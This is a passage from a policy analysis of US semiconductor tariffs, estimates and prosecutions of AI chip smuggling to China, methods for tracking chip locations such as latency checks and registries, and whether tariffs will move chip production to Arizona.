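The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, calls its own figures upper bounds in *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection*. It also notes that rising trade on both legs of a route does not prove that the same goods travelled both.

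AI servers have mostly been untaxed, so importers have had little reason to disguise them, but Phase 2 could change this. Customs would have to know which chip a server contains and, if the exemptions survive, how the buyer will use it. Importers who lied about either would save 25% of the price of some of the most expensive goods in the tariff schedule. Fisman and Wei's results suggest that the temptation to lie would be greatest if Phase 2 taxed some servers heavily and similar ones not at all.

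### How many chips reach China

Estimates of chip smuggling have grown quickly. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. It expected more organised smuggling later (CNAS, 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

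Epoch AI's newer median estimate of smuggling by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about a third of the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach that figure. On the export side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total, then discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by their likely sales and allowed for buyers who skip the dealers, which gave about 700,000. The combined median is closer to the higher estimate partly because averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

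The two medians are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. The Chinese-side estimate uses much of CNAS's method, so its agreement with CNAS is not independent confirmation. On the export side, the cases involving Super Micro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 90% of the alleged total.

The Megaspeed allegation is the weaker of the two. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and when Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they did not have Megaspeed's servers (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Without Megaspeed, the alleged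 total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This fits the other figures. If rented chips are 23% of the total and a third of the rest is smuggled, they add up to 49%. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale there in December 2025.

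The November 2026 chip rule may have added to the supply. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule, and that a vendor called GPU Mart credited it with a surge in sales. Dealers' offers are weak evidence of how many chips they hold, since several dealers may be advertising the same stock. Still, a foreign data centre that loses its Chinese tenants has spare chips, which it can sell to a buyer in China for several times what they cost.

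### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought five cases over Nvidia hardware bound for China, against 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. The table lists the cases with published quantities. The table's figure for Taiwan assumes eight chips per server, each with nearly four times the processing performance of an H100.

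| Case | Hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, United States | Servers worth $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| Three people, Singapore | Servers worth $390 million | 15,600 |
| Nine people, Keelung, Taiwan | 74 B300 servers | 2,200 |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 H100s | 1,800 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | H100s | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s | 130 |

Most of these figures are allegations that no court has tested. The Super Micro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The only amount it gives for servers reaching China is the $510 million that allegedly arrived between April and May 2025. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty to four counts in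 November, and a former manager of the company's Taiwanese arm is still at large.

Limited data centre capacity is another reason to doubt that the servers stayed in Southeast Asia. Grunewald writes that the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre space to run them, while all of Thailand has a few hundred.

In the Keelung case, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China. Those 74 would cost about $44 million at the American price and could fetch as much as $250 million at November's highest asking price.

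These cases also show that an American import duty could have done little. Only the Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa cases clearly involve chips that left from the United States, and together they make up about 2% of the computing power in the table. In the Super Micro case, a duty would have applied to any server whose chips entered the United States for assembly, but not to those the company built in Asia.

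More American purchases may come to light. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese ownership. Some such companies have leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A Phase 2 duty without exemptions would make these purchases more expensive, but at current Chinese prices it would do little to stop a determined smuggler.

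### Do the same people move both?

Tariff evaders and chip smugglers use some of the same countries, but their goods go in opposite directions. The White House report focuses on Chinese goods that enter the United States through places such as Mexico, Vietnam and Malaysia. The chip cases run mainly through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan. Of the three countries the White House singles out, only Malaysia is among the five that now need a licence for advanced chips. The White House also lists more than 40 countries as elevated risks, so some overlap with the chip routes is almost inevitable.

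The firms also appear to differ. The rerouting firms in Vietnam that Iyoha and colleagues identified handle ordinary manufactured goods, and those with Chinese or Hong Kong owners account for more than half of the rerouting that the tariffs caused. The alleged chip diverters are cloud companies, server company staff and brokers, plus a supposed estate agent that had never completed a property deal. No public case shows one firm doing both. Both trades need freight companies and people who can set up a business quickly, so some of them could well serve both, but nobody has documented this.

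Chip smuggling and tariff rerouting leave similar traces. Nearly all the extra rerouting in Vietnam came from newly founded firms, and rerouters exported about $10,000 more to the United States per worker than other firms in the same industry. Grunewald describes little-known companies that order far more chips than their business could use. Screening for new firms whose trade is out of proportion to their size could therefore help detect both, even if the smugglers and rerouters are unconnected.

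Tariffs could also help smugglers by moving electronics manufacturing to Southeast Asia. Computers, telecoms equipment and electrical machinery make up 41% of the trade that the Coalition for Prosperous America's *CPA Releases New China Transshipment Monitor* flags as possible transshipment, mostly through assembly plants in the region. As more servers pass lawfully through Malaysian warehouses, a missing one becomes harder to notice. This effect is probably small compared with that of the region's data centre boom, which brings in far more AI chips than tariffs do.

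### Who does the checking

BIS has roughly 600 staff, while U.S. Customs and Border Protection has more than 60,000 and a regular budget of around $20 billion a year, though most of its people guard the border or process travellers. When CNAS wrote in June 2025, BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went on enforcement, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) drew a similar contrast in November between the cases and the money available to police them.

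The administration is putting more effort into stopping tariff evasion. Customs is developing an AI system that will compare shipment data, routes and product codes to find inconsistencies, and the Justice Department has made trade fraud a top enforcement priority, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Eskenazi and Levinson write that the system will also check where components come from.

The new system will do little directly against chip smuggling, because it examines goods entering the United States, and diverted chips are either leaving the country or were never in it. It could help if customs applied it to exports. Customs already inspects outgoing cargo on behalf of BIS, and software that can flag a shipment of Vietnamese furniture with an unusual history could presumably also flag suspicious server orders, such as one from an estate agent.

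There is no public evidence that tariff work has taken investigators away from chip cases, but the incentives favor tariff cases. Exiger estimates lost duty at $19–34 billion a year, roughly 60 to 110 times what the White House wanted to spend on BIS. A prosecutor or customs manager with limited staff can show a quick financial return on tariff cases, while the benefit of stopping a chip shipment isn't counted as revenue.

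The law also gives informants much more to gain from reporting tariff evasion than from reporting the smuggling of servers to China. Under the False Claims Act, a private person who knows that a company is evading duties can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Export controls have no equivalent, and CNAS wants Congress to create one.

The January chip tariff narrows this difference slightly. Suppose a company imports H200s duty-free by claiming they are for an American data centre, then ships them to China. It has evaded a 25% duty as well as broken export rules, so an informant could probably sue over the unpaid duty, which would be $25 million on $100 million of chips, before any penalties. A smuggler who buys the same chips from a distributor in Malaysia never files an American customs declaration, so there is no unpaid duty to sue over.

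## Tracking chips with customs records and other tools

Besides supporting lawsuits over unpaid duty, customs declarations could help officials track chips before anyone diverts them. To track a chip, a regulator needs a serial number tied to an owner, the place where the chip is installed, an update whenever someone sells or moves it, and a way to check that the record is true.

American officials already collect two kinds of trade records that can partly track chips. Importers file an entry with U.S. Customs and Border Protection, and exporters file shipment details through a separate electronic system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Customs and the Census Bureau can all search the export filings, which are not public.

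| What a regulator needs | US import entry | US export filing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each chip | Customs code, quantity, value and origin, but no serial number | Export control code, quantity and value, but no serial number |
| Owner | Importer and recipient, either of which may be a middleman | Exporter and foreign recipient |
| Place | A delivery address and, for some chips, a broad category of use | Destination country and delivery address |
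| Updates on resale | None | None for sales between foreign companies |
| Way to check | Cargo inspections and audits of the importer | Visits to the buyer abroad |

Export filings are more useful than import records because they show the intended recipient abroad. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), BIS already looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to buyers. But a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia appears in neither US import nor US export records.

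### What importers declare

The January 2026 chip tariff added the intended use of imported chips to customs records. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), anyone importing goods in the three affected customs codes must choose one of nine headings. One heading is for chips that owe the 25% duty, one is for goods outside the performance bands, and seven are for exempt uses. An importer claiming the data centre exemption enters heading 9903.79.03 and does not pay the 25% duty.

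The guidance repeats the 100-megawatt test but does not require the importer to name the site, list serial numbers or attach a certificate. White & Case found no instructions on how to prove any of the exempt uses. Older customs rules are stricter. For example, an importer who claims a lower duty on machinery because it is for farming must keep and submit evidence of how the buyer used it. EY (2026) advised chip importers to set up their own end-use certification and to watch for an official notice that makes certification compulsory.

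The proof therefore stays with the importer, who must keep entry records for five years under general customs law and produce them if Customs asks. The guidance does not provide for BIS to see the declarations. Customs already shares import filings with other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, so giving BIS access would probably be simple. BIS has an interest in the data because it ran the investigation that led to the tariff.

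BIS would not learn much about the most powerful chips from access to customs records. A GB300 rack falls outside the performance bands, so its importer declares it under the same heading as an ordinary office server. The rack may also count as one unit, although it holds 72 chips.

Customs records are best for H200s sent to China under licence. An independent laboratory must test these chips in the United States first, so they have both an import entry and an export filing. The licence requires most of this paperwork, and the tariff adds only the duty record. Once the chips reach China, BIS depends on the buyer's own security procedures.

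### One shipment under two tariffs

The design of a tariff affects whether importers tell the truth. Suppose a company imports 100 servers, each with eight H200s, at $300,000 per server. A 25% duty on the $30 million shipment is $7.5 million.

If the tariff has no exemptions, the easiest way to avoid it is to declare the servers as H100 models, which fall below the performance band. The two kinds of server look much alike, so an officer would have to check the model numbers. An importer caught committing fraud owes the duty and a civil penalty of up to the domestic value of the goods, roughly $30 million here. With a 10% chance of being caught, a false declaration costs $3.75 million on average, half the duty on an honest one. An honest declaration is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. Each undetected false declaration also removes 800 H200s from the official count and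 adds 800 H100s that do not exist.

A data centre exemption changes this for some importers:

| Who imports the shipment | Duty if honest, no exemption | Duty if honest, with the exemption | Most tempting lie under the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a new 150-megawatt AI site in Texas | $7.5 million | $0 | None |
| Company with a 20-megawatt site in Texas | $7.5 million | $7.5 million, unless another exemption applies | Claim that the chips are for a bigger site |
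| Reseller who plans to divert the chips to China | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | Claim that the chips are for an American data centre |

The company with the 150-megawatt site has nothing to gain by calling its H200s something else and would risk a penalty, so officials get an accurate count of its chips. The smaller company and the reseller can still save $7.5 million by lying, but their lie is easier to test because officers can visit a supposed data centre months later, whereas they have to catch a false model number while the boxes are at the port. If that raises the chance of detection to 30%, lying costs $11.25 million on average, and even the reseller would do better to pay the tariff.

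The declaration needs to include details that officers can check, and it currently doesn't. A useful certificate would name the building, list the serial numbers and require the importer to report any sale or move for several years. With $75,000 of duty at stake on each server, few importers would refuse to fill it in.

The government would give up about $9,400 in duty per chip to get that information. Congress could instead require the same certificate from every importer of advanced chips without charging a tariff. The best argument for an exemption is that the customs forms, officers and penalties already exist. But the records would cover only chips that enter the United States, so they would miss any that smugglers buy abroad.

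### Measuring distance by delay

Purpose-built tools are meant to show where a chip is after it crosses the border. The one that has attracted the most interest uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random message over the internet. The chip signs the message with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip.

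Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives over such fibre within one millisecond of a request must have come from at most 100 kilometres away. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) uses this limit to test claims about where computers on the internet are. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

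A slow reply proves much less because the chip may be far away, or the network may be congested or the route indirect, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. Combining timings from several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud chip in which the timings ruled out all but two of 11 false data centre locations and correctly allowed the true one. That is accurate enough to show that a chip is on the wrong continent.

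A smuggler could try to defeat the check with a relay. The chip sits in China, and a private fibre link carries the landmark's messages to and from an approved country. The relay adds delay, so the check works only if the regulator allows little more time than an honest chip needs. *5G CATS* (2026), a design for checking chips through 5G base stations, gives the distance that a relay can hide:

hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (longest delay accepted − shortest honest delay) / 2

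Each extra millisecond of tolerance in the reply time can hide another 100 kilometres of ordinary fibre. *5G CATS* sets the limit so that only one legitimate reply in a thousand fails. If that leaves a tolerance of 5 milliseconds, a relay could hide 500 kilometres, which is too little to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. But Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a tolerance of 1.5 milliseconds there would be enough to make a chip just inside China appear to be in Hanoi.

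Regulators face a similar choice over what signal speed to assume. Most internet traffic takes indirect routes, and nearly all measured paths are slower than four-ninths of the speed of light. At that speed, a one-millisecond reply would place a chip within 67 kilometres, instead of the 100 kilometres implied by two-thirds of the speed of light. But a smuggler with a straight private fibre could exceed four-ninths and make the chip seem closer than it is. Signals in ordinary fibre cannot exceed two-thirds, but hollow-core fibre, already in commercial use, carries light at close to its speed in a vacuum. A cautious regulator would therefore assume that a one-millisecond reply could come from up to 150 kilometres away. Even at that speed, a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore.

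Timing shows only how far away the responding device is. If a smuggler extracts a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Johor can respond for a chip in Shenzhen with no extra delay. A smuggler who controls a landmark can also fake the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips such as the H100 are probably too weakly protected against reinstalling old firmware, which could let an owner remove a location check that Nvidia adds later. A chip in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet gives no response, though a missing response can still be a reason to investigate.

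The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. The top of that range is about 3% of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in its 2027 financial year.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that delay-based checks backed by physical inspections are the most practical option, but that their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. The checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them, according to Tavenner, who interviewed one of the researchers.

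### Registries, inspections and returned chips

A delay check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but an investigator also needs to know whether it should be there. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. BIS has no list of these locations. Its licence and export records show what companies have shipped, not what a data centre holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep them and report twice a year.

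Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Resales abroad are hard to track because chips can pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert chips or ignore obvious warning signs. A reseller in Bangkok must also follow American export rules, but BIS would need the Thai government's help to inspect the reseller's records.

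With a registry, BIS could ask an owner to send in particular chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship the chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would leave little time to bring back any that were in China. They think the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 controlled chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year, which would be nine a year in a fleet of 2,000.

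That comparison looks too optimistic for small fleets. If an owner has diverted 10% of its chips, BIS would need to request about 30 at random to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. This sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet. It is more than three times the number of chips that a fleet of 2,000 replaces in a normal year, but only a third of the number that a fleet of 20,000 replaces.

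Inspectors can also visit in person, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective but expensive. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who only read labels would have missed the alleged swap. A test that powers up a sample of chips and checks their secret keys would be much harder to fake.

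Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking staff to hold up a code or open a rack chosen on the spot.

### Reporting under the November rule

The November 2026 chip rule partly serves as a registry in the five countries it singles out for diversion risk. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule's licence requirement applies to transfers within a country as well as to exports. If one Malaysian company lawfully sells B300s to another, BIS should therefore learn about the sale from the licence application, whereas customs records would not show it.

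Reports serve the same purpose for American-owned companies there. Morrison Foerster points out that the separate control on serving Chinese customers applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. A data centre owner therefore has to keep track of its customers after the chips arrive.

All this information comes from companies, so it is reliable only if they report honestly. Smugglers will not apply for resale licences. But if BIS puts the reports in one database, it can compare a chip's intended location with the result of a delay check or an inspection.

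### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress may soon require location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In July, the bill was expected to be included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, with the final text due in December.

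The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips going abroad. The options listed in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) are regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, delay-based checks, and other methods the secretary approves. The law could therefore pass without putting a location check on any chip.

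Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, and the staged servers in the Super Micro case support it. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring short-notice inspections.

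In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

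The claim that tracking chips is infeasible is hard to sustain, because Nvidia already has software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but even if all of them were B300s, they would be less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

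The requirement will matter most in Southeast Asia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, points to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. But Nvidia would be checking customers it earns money from. CSET wants an independent organisation, certified by BIS, to run the verification servers.

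Nvidia also sells mostly through intermediaries. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that knowing the end users is "a real problem" because they are not Nvidia's customers (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A smuggler who buys from a reseller may never install the software.

### Who will accept a tracker

Location checks need the cooperation of chip owners, and trade conflict has made that cooperation harder to get. On 31 July 2025, weeks after the US government allowed sales of the H20 to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

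A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch because the chip only has to sign a short message and keeps working whatever the result. However, a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that an American firmware update does only that. The buyer will more readily suspect a hidden kill switch when the US government is also raising tariffs on the buyer's country.

The evidence about buyers outside China is thinner. Huang told senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence, but Mollman and Feldman do not report any that have refused. Governments do have one reason to be wary, which is that BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Data showing that chips are missing from Malaysian data centres could therefore harm Malaysian exporters of furniture or rubber gloves, so a Malaysian official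 might reasonably prefer that nobody collects it. Washington could reduce that fear by promising to use location data only against the companies involved.

### Where customs records could help

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a facility with the material that leaves it, and treat an unexplained difference as a warning. BIS could do something similar with import and export records. Suppose importers paid the chip tariff on 40,000 H200s in a year, while exporters reported shipping 50,000 abroad. The other 10,000 must have entered under an exemption for American use or before the tariff began. Some would have innocent explanations, such as a cloud company moving its own servers abroad, but investigators would know which importers to ask.

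The comparison would work much better if both forms required serial numbers. Officials could then match chips one by one, and every import entry could start a registry record with a known owner and location. Resale reports, delay checks and inspections would have to supply the rest of the record.

None of this would reveal a server that never enters the United States. It would also miss a shipment with false export papers unless an officer opened the box.

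## Tariffs as an incentive to make chips in the United States

A chip that stays inside the United States from the wafer to the data centre never passes through customs, so nobody pays a tariff on it. The administration expects chipmakers to move production to America to avoid a wider chip tariff. They will do so only if the tariff is higher than the extra cost of making the chip in America, and if they think it will last for much of a factory's life.

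### The break-even tariff

The lowest tariff that makes American production worthwhile is:

break-even tariff = extra cost of making the chip in the United States / declared value of the imported chip

The AI chip in the earlier example enters the country at $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make. Memory accounts for about two-thirds of that cost, leaving about $2,500 for everything else, so TSMC's wafers cost at most that much per chip and probably much less.

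Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States vary. The research firm TechInsights puts it below 10% for processing a wafer, because automation keeps labour under 2% of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects chips from Arizona to cost 5–20% more than Taiwanese ones (investingLive, 2025). Tom's Hardware also mentions a rumour that TSMC charges 30% more.

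If wafers made in the United States cost 20% more, they add at most $500 to the cost of a chip. A 25% duty on the finished chip is $7,500, so a 1.7% tariff would be enough to offset the extra cost.

But the declared value could be much lower than $30,000. If Nvidia imports the chip itself, customs may start from the price Nvidia paid its manufacturers, and American law excludes the value of design work done in the United States. The duty would then be about $1,875, and the break-even tariff would be 6.7%.

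Packaging is a bigger complication, because a die made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan comes back as an imported chip. The January 2026 proclamation lets importers use chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, which may allow them to deduct the value of American dies. At a 25% tariff, the deduction would save $625 on $2,500 of dies, slightly more than the extra $500 it costs to make them in the United States. The break-even tariff would be 20%, which is the extra cost as a share of the dies' value.

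| Treatment of a chip with American dies | 10% premium | 20% premium | 30% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip exempt, duty otherwise due on $30,000 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Whole chip exempt, duty otherwise due on $7,500 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Only the value of the dies deducted | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| No relief | No tariff is enough | No tariff is enough | No tariff is enough |

Chipmakers also have to guess how long a tariff will last. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, build the capacity and reach high volume. If a chipmaker thinks a 25% tariff has a 10% chance of repeal each year, and its factory will open in five years and run for ten, it can expect an average tariff of just under 10% over those ten years. With a 20% chance of repeal each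 year, the average is below 4%. That is still enough of an incentive to make dies in the United States if using them exempts the whole chip from the tariff, but not if importers can deduct only the value of the dies.

Chipmakers have reason to give tariffs little weight when deciding where to build, because recent tariffs have changed so quickly. The emergency country tariffs lasted less than a year. The steel tariff went to 25% in February 2025 and 50% in June, expanded to many more products in August, and came off hundreds of products in April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

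### Why a much dearer building adds little to a wafer

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, has said that building a fab, or chip factory, costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). That can still be consistent with a wafer premium of 10%, because most of the money in a fab goes on machines, which cost about the same everywhere.

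Suppose a Taiwanese fab costs $20 billion, with $4 billion for the building and $16 billion for the machines. At 4.5 times the price, the American building costs $18 billion and the whole fab $34 billion, 70% more. But the building lasts about 20 years, while companies usually write off the machines over about five, so yearly depreciation rises from $3.4 billion to $4.1 billion, or 21%. If depreciation is half the cost of a wafer, the wafer costs about 10% more.

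Later fabs should also be cheaper than the first. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) argues that the widely quoted 150% cost figure is a rule of thumb for a first fab at a new site with an unskilled workforce.

TSMC has a gross margin of 67.7% and can afford the extra cost of its foreign fabs. It expects them to lower its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and by 3–4 points later. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 2–3 points is about $3–5 billion a year.

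### What Arizona makes, and when

The construction schedule in Arizona suggests that time, packaging and skills are bigger obstacles to making chips in the United States than cost. A modest tariff may therefore move less production than it would if cost were the only obstacle.

| TSMC Arizona | Technology | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | 2020 | In volume production since late 2024 |
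| Fab 2 | 3 nm | 2022 | Machines due from late 2026, output in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 | 2024 | Machines due from September 2027 |
| Fab 4 | 2 nm or newer | 2025 | Site preparation in July 2026 |
| Fab 5 | 2 nm or newer | 2025 | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | 2025 | Preparatory work in July 2026 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab is a success by most measures. Its yields (the share of chips that work) now match those in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab contributes to TSMC's profits. Its AI chip dies still go to Taiwan for packaging. The Arizona packaging plants may open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

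Such dates are uncertain, as the second fab shows. When it announced the fab, TSMC (2022) planned to start 3 nm production there in 2026. By the final CHIPS Act award two years later, the date was 2028, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the programme. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the start in the third quarter of 2027. Strong demand may have helped TSMC recover some of the lost time.

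Skilled workers make up little of the cost, but they are scarce, and a tariff does nothing to train more of them. In 2023 TSMC blamed a delay at its first Arizona fab on a shortage of workers experienced in installing chipmaking machines, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan.

Wafer capacity looks like less of a problem in the long run. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond once all announced projects are finished, according to TrendForce. The bottlenecks for AI chips have been advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than wafers, and the United States has little capacity for either.

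Expanding U.S. memory production will take time too. SK Hynix held a groundbreaking ceremony on 27 August 2026 for a plant in Indiana costing more than $4 billion (황, 2026, *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*). The plant will package high-bandwidth memory.

TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports that the company is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs there, and that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, does not expect American capacity to match the island's. In October, Wei said TSMC was considering working with Elon Musk's Terafab chip project in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

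### The CHIPS Act and the decisions before the tariffs

TSMC made its first three commitments in Arizona before any tariff applied to Taiwanese chips. It chose Phoenix for a $12 billion project in 2020, raised the total to $40 billion in 2022, and raised it again to more than $65 billion in 2024, when it added a third fab. The 2024 increase came as NIST announced preliminary terms for a grant under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production.

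The final award in November 2024 gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and access to $5 billion in loans. In *Statement from President Joe Biden on Final CHIPS Award for TSMC* (2024), Biden credited his administration's policies with nearly $450 billion of private investment in semiconductors. That total surely includes some projects companies would have built anyway.

TSMC added the remaining $200 billion in two steps. It pledged $100 billion in March 2025, after Trump had threatened to tax imported chips but shortly before the country tariffs, and another $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July increase to the trade deal with Taiwan. Wei told investors that the increase was meant to meet demand from American customers and that its schedule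 would depend on the market. Huang cited both demand and government policy.

Demand probably explains why TSMC is building so much, since the company expects its revenue to grow by more than 40% in 2026. The tariff threat more plausibly affected where it builds. A company already planning new capacity needs much less persuasion to put part of it in Arizona than one that would have to close a working fab in Taiwan to do so.

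The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping a fab. A 2025 law raised it to 35% for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in early December.

A 35% credit on the $34 billion American fab would be worth about $12 billion, most of the $14 billion gap with Taiwan. Because the credit also covers machines, it would bring the yearly charge below the Taiwanese level. This suggests the subsidy could close the cost gap without a tariff. TSMC still expects lower margins abroad, so the example must omit some costs, probably those from the site's small scale, start-up and expensive supplies.

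A tax credit is more dependable for a chipmaker than a tariff because the money arrives when the fab is built. Subsidies still carry some risk, since in 2025 the administration converted grants it owed Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. They are also expensive. TSMC's grant alone comes to about $1.1 million for each of the 6,000 manufacturing jobs that its first three fabs will create. Taxpayers pay for subsidies, while chip buyers pay most of a tariff, starting years before any new factory opens.

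### Exemptions for companies that invest

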